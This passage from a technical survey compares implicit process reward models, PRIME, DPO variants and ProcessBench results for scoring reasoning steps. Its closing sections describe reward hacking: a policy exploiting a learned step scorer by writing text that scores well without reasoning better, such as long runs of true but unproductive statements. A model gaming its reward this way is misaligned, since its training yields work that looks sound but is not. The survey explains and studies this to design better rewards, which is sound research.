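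Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain how this is possible in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that an implicit reward can separate right from wrong answers by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of the right ones grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a margin of 0.1, that factor is about 7. If the reference model produces a right answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model might produce one seven times in a billion and still rank answers perfectly. In their experiment, a model learned to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never wrote a correct route.

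### PRIME: updating the step scores during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could use dense scores of this kind, but a policy soon learns to exploit a fixed scorer. Refreshing an ordinary PRM takes new step labels every time, whereas an implicit PRM needs only the outcomes that a verifier already provides. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built PRIME on this difference. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. Each iteration goes like this:

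1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts.
2. A program compares mathematical answers with the known results, or computes the share of tests that a piece of code passes.
3. A filter drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
4. The implicit PRM gives every token of the remaining answers its log-ratio as a reward.
5. The implicit PRM trains on the outcomes of these same answers, with the cross-entropy loss.
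6. The policy trains on an advantage that combines the token rewards with the outcome.

Leaving out an optional discount on later tokens, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{s \ge t}\big[r_\phi(y_s) - b\big] + \big[R(y) - \bar R\big].$$

Here $r_\phi(y_s)$ is the implicit reward of token $s$, $b$ is the average token reward in the other three answers, $R(y)$ is the outcome, and $\bar R$ is the average outcome of the other three.

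This example uses the three-step solution from the table, treats each step as one token, and sets $b$ to zero. If one of the other three answers is right, the outcome part is −0.33 for every step. The step rewards from each point onward add up to −0.10, −0.20 and −0.25, so the advantages are −0.43, −0.53 and −0.58. The faulty division gets the largest penalty, but the correct multiplication still gets about three quarters as much, because PRIME adds the step rewards to the score for the whole answer instead of replacing that score.

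Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same kind of training with outcome rewards alone.

| Training | Updates | Average (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | LeetCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned start | 0 | 28.8 | 66.2 | 3.3 | 21.7 |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 36.9 | 73.2 | 20.0 | 28.3 |
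| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| PRIME | 160 | 36.5 | 72.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 31.1 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 | 79.2 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

After 240 updates, PRIME is 4.1 points ahead. Cui and colleagues also report that it reached the same reward on the training problems with 2.5 times fewer samples. However, PRIME's average didn't improve between updates 80 and 160, then rose by 4.5 points by update 240, so a comparison at a single point is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because the added term changes each answer's total reward and the size of the updates, as well as how credit is distributed among tokens.

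The scorer that started from the fine-tuned model and kept learning did best. Starting instead from EurusPRM, which had already trained on extra solutions, gave worse results. This fits Tang and colleagues' experiments on online preference training, where fresh data also helped more than a larger supply of old data.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same principle to agents that act over many turns. Its scorer trains on pairs of complete runs with a DPO-style loss, uses the previous policy as its reference model, and rewards each action with that action's log-ratio.

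### Scores that depend on wording

An implicit reward depends on the exact tokens of an answer, which may be its main weakness. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model became less accurate when they required its score to be a sum of log probabilities. One popular explanation was that an implicit reward model must also learn to write good answers, which is harder than judging them. The graph experiment is evidence against this, because its model judged answers almost perfectly but could not write a correct one.

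Razin and colleagues trace the problem to how each type of reward changes during training. An explicit reward model reads its score from the hidden vector $h$ at the end of an answer. If only the output layer learns, one update on a pair changes the score of a new answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\langle h(y),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l) \rangle.$$

Hidden vectors largely reflect meaning, so when training raises the reward of the chosen answer, the reward of a paraphrase rises too. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the answers contain. Tokens that match those in the chosen answer also gain reward, but a different token that would fit in the same place can lose it. For example, raising the probability of "agree" takes probability from its synonyms, because they compete for the same position.

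They tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. After training on four phrasings of each response, both kinds of reward model ranked those phrasings perfectly. On new phrasings of the same responses, the explicit reward model was right every time and the implicit one about 2% of the time. The implicit model had learned the preference for particular words and reversed it for their synonyms.

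Real data produced a more mixed picture. These are average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Similar answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Similar answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
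| RewardMATH | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for reasoning. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward ranked solutions from another mathematics set no better than chance, while the explicit reward ranked them almost perfectly. In the third row, however, the implicit reward did much better than the explicit one on mathematics and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

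All of these tests concern complete answers. The weakness could plausibly extend to steps, because a step's score is part of the same sum, but the experiments don't establish that it does. If it does, "126 ÷ 7 = 18" and "each class gets eighteen" could receive quite different scores.

### Finding the first error

Picking the best of several solutions tests step scores only indirectly, since a scorer can choose well without locating the errors in the others. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests error location directly, using 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, a model must identify the first wrong step or judge the whole solution correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer that accepts everything gets zero. A scorer that located the first error in 18% of faulty solutions and accepted 40%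 of correct ones would get about 25.

Implicit PRMs score at about that level. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports an average F1 of 23.8 when the running sum is used to judge whether a step is correct, and 25.4 when each step's own log-ratio is used. In tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues (*FreePRM*, 2025), EurusPRM scored somewhat higher, at 31.3.

Part of the trouble may be that the benchmark requires a cutoff. Rafailov and colleagues show that on text written by the reference model, the average log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence. It can't be positive, so the running sum tends to sink as a solution gets longer, even without an error. This does little harm when the task is to rank solutions to one problem, but it makes "below zero" a poor sign of a mistake. (The benchmark's solutions need not come from the reference model, so the argument applies only loosely.)

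The outcome labels are also less reliable on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reach the correct final answer contain a faulty step. The share rises to 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. In training on outcomes from problems like these, about half of the solutions labeled good would contain a mistake in the reasoning.

Step labels from rollouts don't solve the problem either. The margin that Sun and colleagues report implies that a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored about 29, while their own method reached 53.0 with no true step labels. Their method turns final outcomes into provisional step labels and gives the model a way to account for the noise in them. These results suggest that the log-ratio reading leaves out information that outcome labels could provide.

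A newer paper, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), reports a conflicting result, a very low F1 for a PRM trained on provisional labels. The strongest model in its comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, was trained with large-scale step supervision, and the paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark. Different starting models or different handling of label noise could explain the conflict.

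### How much the model could already do

To help separate the effect of the labels from the ability the model started with, Yuan and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting point of their implicit PRMs, to score steps by plain log probability, with no training on their outcome labels. The table shows accuracy when each scorer picks one of 64 solutions.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution (%) | Chosen by the starting model (%) | Chosen after DPO training (%) |
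|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.6 | 18.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 52.2 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.2 | 71.0 | 72.2 |

The starting model already provides 7.8 of the 9 points gained on solutions by the 70-billion-parameter model, but less than half of the gain on solutions by Mistral. The new labels therefore added most on solutions from the weaker model and very little on those from the stronger one. However, Meta had already trained the starting model, Llama 3, with several rounds of DPO, so some of its ability may come from earlier preference pairs.

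Training without labels leads to a similar conclusion. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step scorer from a language model's own judgments about where the first error lies, and describes this as distilling an ability the model already had. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which models developed, during reinforcement learning, a similar ability to judge their own steps.

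The Mistral row shows that whole-answer labels add information, and PRIME suggests that a policy can benefit from it. But much of the apparent knowledge of steps was in the model before training on these labels, and the log-ratios are much better for choosing between solutions than for finding the line where one fails.

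## Combining preference learning with process reward models

Log-ratios from whole-answer training are poor at locating errors. Training a process reward model (PRM) on judgments of individual steps is a more direct way to get step scores. The PRM's scores can then determine how heavily DPO weights each step in a pair of answers. Preference learning can also improve PRMs, because training them with comparison-based losses, including DPO's, can make them more accurate.

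### How a PRM learns and how its scores combine

A PRM is usually a language model that reads a problem and a partial solution, then outputs the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct. In the training data, each step has a label $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, give the usual loss for a solution with $H$ steps:

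$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\Big[c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

In the pencil problem, the division 126 ÷ 7 = 16 has the label 0. If the PRM gives it a 90% chance of being correct, the step's loss is 2.3. At 10%, the loss is 0.1.

After training, the PRM can score every step of a finished solution in a single pass. Choosing between solutions requires one score for each, so the step scores must be combined. Suppose the four steps of the faulty pencil solution get 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.15. The table compares it with two other solutions in which every step scores 0.95.

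| Rule | Faulty pencil solution | Four steps at 0.95 | Twelve steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last score | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product of the step scores estimates the chance that every step is correct, but it favors short solutions. The minimum score doesn't depend on length in this way, but it ignores every step except the worst. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried both rules in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and found almost no difference, with 78.2% of problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

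Using the last score only makes sense if each label means "everything up to here is correct". *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) labeled steps this way, so every step after the first major mistake counts as wrong. If each step were labeled separately, the correct addition 16 + 5 = 21 could give the faulty solution a high last score.

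### Two early studies with different answers

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of step labels and outcome labels on GSM8K. They sampled 96 solutions to each test problem from a 70-billion-parameter policy. To choose among these solutions, they trained a PRM on human step labels and an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) on whether each solution reached the right answer. Human raters also checked solutions with correct final answers for mistakes in the reasoning.

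| Policy training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answer (%) | Wrong step in a solution with the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement on final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Reinforcement on final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |

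Both kinds of label gave similar final-answer accuracy. The soundness of the reasoning depended much more on how the policy was trained. Reinforcing final answers alone left many more faulty steps than fine-tuning on worked solutions, even when the ORM chose the solution. In one example, the policy got the right number of face masks but wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The error rates are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% error rate would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step, and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

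The ORM was trained only on outcome labels, yet its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found clearer evidence in favor of step labels. They trained much larger reward models, starting from GPT-4, and tested them on competition problems from MATH. Human labelers rated each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of these, the researchers chose solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly despite their wrong answers, because obvious mistakes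 would have taught the model less. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

The PRM selected correct solutions more often than the ORM or a majority vote did, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams newer than the training data, selecting from 100 solutions per question gave 72.9% accuracy with the PRM, 63.8% with the ORM and 61.3% with a majority vote.

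That comparison used different training solutions for the two reward models, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled version with small models. The large PRM provided the labels instead of humans, and every small reward model trained on the same solutions. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size, even when the outcome label marked a solution correct only if the large PRM accepted all its steps. Under that label, solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps no longer counted as correct, so the outcome-trained model's remaining disadvantage must have come from labels that didn't show where the errors were.

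Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the DeepMind result to the amount of step data. In their experiments, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and outperformed it as the number of step labels grew. DeepMind's numbers are consistent with this explanation. Its PRM had step labels on only 1,560 solutions, while the ORM trained on 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 680,000. But the PRM started from the ORM's parameters, so it had already learned from the outcome labels. Its result doesn't show that 1,560 labeled solutions would have been enough by themselves.

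Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions and left reinforcement learning for later work. A reward model that chooses well might still work poorly as a training reward, because a policy can change how it writes during training to get higher scores.

Human labels were also too expensive for most groups. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift toward labels from automated search. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) led this shift by labeling steps with rollouts. PPO with rewards from a PRM trained on these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. These gains are over the starting model, so they include whatever PPO would have achieved with outcome rewards alone.

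Rollout labels can be wrong about single steps. Under one common rule, a step counts as correct if any of several completions from that step reaches the right answer. After the wrong division in the pencil problem, 5% of completions reach the right answer by luck. With eight completions, the rule would label that division correct about a third of the time.

### Weighting every step in a DPO pair

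Unlike Step-DPO, Full-Step-DPO keeps complete solutions and uses a PRM to give each step its own weight. Xu and colleagues start from problems with known answers and do the following:

1. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model writes 32 solutions to each problem. A copy of the model with a classification layer learns to score the steps.
2. The resulting PRM scores every step of the candidate solutions for DPO. The four right solutions with the highest average score and the four wrong ones with the lowest form 16 pairs.
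3. The policy trains on these pairs with weighted steps.

The gradient for a pair keeps DPO's overall factor, but multiplies the term for each step by a weight $\alpha_i$. With $r_i$ for the PRM's score of step $i$, the weights are

$$\alpha_i^{\text{chosen}} = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^{\text{rejected}} = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}.$$

High-scoring steps in the chosen solution get the strongest push up, and low-scoring steps in the rejected one get the strongest push down. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the scores affect the weights. Xu and colleagues used 0.5, which keeps the differences small. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no step can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another. With the scores from the earlier table, the four steps of the rejected pencil solution get weights of 0.20, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.30. Each of the two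 sound steps still gets about two thirds of the penalty that the faulty division gets.

The step labels are also less informative than the name "process reward model" suggests. Each step is labeled with the outcome of the whole solution, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepMind's ORM trained on the same kind of label. Jia and colleagues separate the type of reward model from the type of data, since a model that scores steps can learn from outcomes. Using more completions per step makes the labels more precise, but it changed final accuracy by only about a point, so Xu and colleagues used fewer.

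They tested the method on four models that had already been through fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Starting model | MATH, before (%) | DPO (%) | Step-DPO (%) | Full-Step-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO did best on both MATH and GSM8K with all four models. But on the two stronger models, its lead over Step-DPO on MATH is half a point or less, which is within the noise. The leads on Mistral and Llama are larger, but with those two models Step-DPO used Lai's published pairs, whose steps came from other models.

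The DPO column is a poor measure of what DPO can do. DPO slightly improved the same fine-tuned Qwen2 model in Lai and colleagues' own test, so the fall to 20.0% here suggests that the settings or the preference pairs were unsuitable.

Another change in the loss could explain part of the improvement. The weights in each solution add up to 1, whereas ordinary DPO gives every step a weight of 1. Even with equal weights, a ten-step solution would therefore have a tenth of its usual gradient. This limits the influence of long solutions and may make training more stable. But Xu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a moderate $\gamma$ and dropped when $\gamma$ was very low, so the step scores probably contribute too.

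### Ranking steps instead of predicting their success rates

A PRM trained on rollouts can learn to predict each step's success rate (regression) or only to rank better steps above worse ones. Ranking can work with less accurate labels. Suppose completions succeed 75% of the time after one step and 12.5% of the time after another, and we estimate each rate from eight rollouts. The estimate for the better step will be off by at least 12.5 percentage points about 69% of the time, but the two estimates will be in the right order 99.6% of the time.

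With enough examples, a regression also averages out random errors like these, but not systematic ones. If a weaker model writes the completions, both success rates may fall, perhaps to 50% and 5%. A regression then learns the lower rates, but the ranking of the two steps stays the same. Ranking loses this advantage when two steps have success rates close enough for noise to reverse their order.

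*rStar-Math* (2025), from Microsoft, trains a step scorer called the process preference model on only the best and worst steps, which avoids comparing steps of similar value. It starts with a search tree that has a value for each step. Among the continuations of the same partial solution, it pairs high-value steps that lead to right answers with low-value steps that lead to wrong ones. The scorer trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The search values are used only to choose the pairs, so the scorer doesn't have to reproduce them. The scorer then guides the next round of search, which produces better solutions for training the policy.

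Li and Li's method, PQM, instead ranks the steps along a single solution. They define a step's value as the chance that an ideal policy would go on to reach the right answer. If such a policy usually follows correct steps with correct ones, and succeeds more often from a sound partial solution than from a faulty one, the values must rise with each correct step and fall with each wrong one, with a large gap between the two groups. The success rates before and after the division in the pencil problem fit this pattern.

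The order comes from the theory, so the input needs only labels of right and wrong. Let $Q$ be the model's score for a step, $C$ the correct steps, and $W$ the wrong ones. The score before the first step, $Q_{c_0}$, is fixed at zero. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PQM}} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w+\zeta}}.$$

This loss adapts the Plackett–Luce model for rankings. Each correct step has to rank above the correct steps before it and all the wrong steps, and the margin $\zeta$ widens the required gap between correct and wrong steps. The loss doesn't rank the wrong steps against one another, because automatic labeling usually marks every step after the first error as wrong without checking it.

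Li and Li trained each scorer on top of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, mostly with Math-Shepherd's labels. Each scorer then chose among 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The columns show which model generated the solutions.

| Scorer | MetaMath-Mistral 7B (%) | MuggleMath 13B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 38.2 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
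| Regression on tree-search values | 27.0 | 26.8 | 41.4 |
| Regression on right/wrong labels | 38.4 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Classification | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| PQM, margin 2 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| PQM, margin 4 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |

The paper emphasizes the improvement from 39.8% to 51.4% on Llama's solutions. That improvement depends on the margin. The setting that produced it did slightly worse than classification on the other two models' solutions, while a margin of 4 beat classification on all three, by 2.0 to 8.0 points. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The gap for Llama is large partly because the classifier got worse with more candidates, falling from 43.6% with eight solutions to 39.8% with 128.

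Regression on tree-search values did worst on the two smaller models' solutions, which is consistent with the argument for ranking. But those values came from a separate procedure with its own heuristics, so the labels differed as well as the losses. Regression on right/wrong labels is a closer comparison, and PQM with a margin of 4 beat it by 5 to 10 points.

In a separate test, removing the margin lowered accuracy on the Mistral model's solutions from 44.6% to 36.4%. Ranking the wrong steps against one another also lowered it, to 40.2%, which supports ignoring their order.

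Li and Li compare the losses on a solution to $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$ that drops a minus sign in its fourth step. The classifier's score falls only from 0.85 to 0.63, which still rates the faulty step as more likely right than wrong. PQM's score, converted to a probability, falls from 0.48 to 0.004. The ranking loss makes the error much easier to see, but the correct third step also has a probability below one half. PQM's scores are therefore better for comparing steps than for estimating how likely each one is to succeed.

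### Using DPO to train a critic

Most PRMs output a score without explanation. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write an analysis of a step and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct. Since the evaluation is ordinary text with a checkable verdict, DPO can train on it just as it does on solutions to math problems.

She and colleagues start with PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for each reasoning step. They use Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to write four evaluations of each case, then fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the roughly 289,000 evaluations whose verdict matches the human label. For the DPO stage, they pair an evaluation that matches the label with one that doesn't, which gives about 269,000 pairs without new human labels. The trained Qwen model writes ten evaluations of each step by default, and the step's score is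 the average probability of "yes".

The table shows results on ProcessBench, the error-location test. The last two columns cover Omni-MATH, the hardest of its four problem sets.

| Model | Source of step labels | Average F1 | Errors located, Omni-MATH (%) | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Rollouts | 31.5 | 14.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Humans | 58.5 | 29.8 | 86.1 |
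| R-PRM, fine-tuning only | Humans | 65.2 | 40.1 | 75.5 |
| R-PRM with DPO | Humans | 70.4 | 55.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts checked by a judge model | 73.5 | 55.2 | 83.0 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | No PRM training | 87.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 |

With human labels from the same source, having the critic write an analysis raised the F1 score from 58.5 to 65.2, and DPO added another 5.2 points. Much of the DPO gain came from making the critic stricter. It found more errors but rejected more correct solutions, and F1 is higher when accuracy on incorrect and correct solutions is more balanced. The plain average of the two accuracies, over all four problem sets, rose by only 2.3 points. When the critic guides a policy, its strictness can lead it to discard a sound line of reasoning.

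As with pairs of math solutions, the chosen answer in these pairs can also be right for a bad reason, and this is more likely here because an evaluation has only two possible verdicts. A muddled analysis that ends in a correct "no" by luck becomes a chosen answer. DPO can still help if sound analyses reach the right verdict more often than muddled ones.

A written analysis can catch errors that don't show up in the arithmetic. One problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime whose digits, reversed, do not form a prime. The solution skipped 19 without checking its reversal, 91, which isn't prime, and answered 23. Two ordinary PRMs scored the final step 0.99 and 0.86, since 23 does have the required property. R-PRM scored it 0.05 after its analysis pointed out that the solution hadn't ruled out the smaller primes.

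She and colleagues also used R-PRM to steer a 7-billion-parameter policy, which wrote eight candidates for each step and continued from the best one. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 41.0% for a single answer to 49.4%, but a majority vote over eight complete solutions reached 48.0% without R-PRM. At ten evaluations per candidate, the guided search needs 80 written evaluations for every step. The same computation could have generated far more solutions for a majority vote.

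### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek experimented with a PRM while developing DeepSeek-R1 and decided against it. It found that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that labeling them is either unreliable or too expensive, and that a learned PRM encourages reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce text that scores well without reasoning better. Retraining the PRM to keep up with the policy also adds cost.

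There is no general way yet to define a step. Line breaks are good enough for short worked solutions, but an agent's action may not be clearly right or wrong when it is taken. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gets around this by having the model compose typed operations, so that a program can check each operation against its declared inputs and outputs. This method needs no step labels or learned scorer, but it covers only reasoning that fits such a format, and a result can have the right type and still be wrong. For example, a rule that a division must return a whole number would accept both 16 and 18, whichever was correct.

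Labeling has improved more. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the Qwen team, traces many of the weaknesses of earlier PRMs to errors in rollout labels, and keeps only the examples on which the rollouts and a judge model agree. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored well above the one trained on human labels in the ProcessBench table, though it had about 1.8 million training examples, compared with 265,000, so quantity may account for some of the difference. A general reasoning model that had never trained as a PRM, o1-mini, located errors better than any of the specialized scorers, so developers who can afford to run such a judge may depend less on step labels.

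Reward hacking is the hardest of the three objections to answer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit flaws in the PRM, which makes it risky to use those scores as the main reward. Choosing among finished solutions can also expose a scorer's flaws. Li and Li's classifier performed worse when it had more candidates to choose from, and Lightman and colleagues saw a similar decline in their ORM on the easiest problems, but not in their PRM. Training a policy on a scorer's output tests the scorer much harder than selection does, so robustness in selection is only weak evidence of robustness in reinforcement learning.

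In an early stage of the PRM800K project, labelers extended solutions one step at a time from steps they had accepted, and often ended up with long runs of reasonable statements that made very little progress. A policy might exploit a reward that adds up the scores for correct steps by writing such statements, since ten of them can receive ten times the reward of one useful inference.

Rewarding progress instead of correctness removes this incentive. A true statement that doesn't advance the solution leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it earns no reward. The change in the chance of success is the step advantage that Jia and colleagues proved to be a safe reward. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), by Setlur and different colleagues, turns this idea into a PRM that estimates how much a step helps a second model finish the problem. But the PRM is learned, so a policy might still find steps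 that only appear to help.

Critics that write out their reasoning, such as R-PRM, may be harder to fool with superficial features because they work through a step before judging it. People can also read the analysis when a score looks wrong. The R-PRM paper tested its critic on fixed solutions and in guided search, but not as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

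Lightman and colleagues had also hoped that process supervision would make models safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of just the result. Uesato and colleagues were more cautious, noting that written reasoning may not reflect the computation inside the network. Scoring a model's reasoning also trains how that reasoning looks, so OpenAI keeps automated graders from seeing the reasoning during reinforcement learning (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, September 2026).

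### What step rewards add to outcome rewards

A fair test would give two training runs the same compute and add step rewards to only one. DeepMind's experiments come close to equal compute, but they replace the outcome reward with step rewards instead of using both. In each round, the policy generated candidates, a selection rule picked some of them, and the policy trained on those. Two of the rules worked on sets of 96 full solutions. One picked a random solution with the right answer, and the other picked the solution the ORM scored highest. In the PRM version, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one the PRM scored highest, which produced about the same amount of text.

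The initial fine-tuned policy got 41.1% of its single answers wrong. Selecting by final answer reduced the error rate to 35.0%, selecting by the PRM to 34.4%, and selecting by the ORM to 31.2%. The step labels therefore added almost nothing to final-answer accuracy here, and the ORM did better with outcome labels alone. This may be because the PRM had only a small set of human labels. GSM8K solutions are also short enough that locating an error is relatively easy.

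PRIME combined process and outcome rewards and outperformed outcome rewards alone, which is more favorable evidence. But the two runs were matched on the number of updates rather than on compute, and PRIME had to run and train an additional model. The outcome-only run could have used that compute for more samples or updates.
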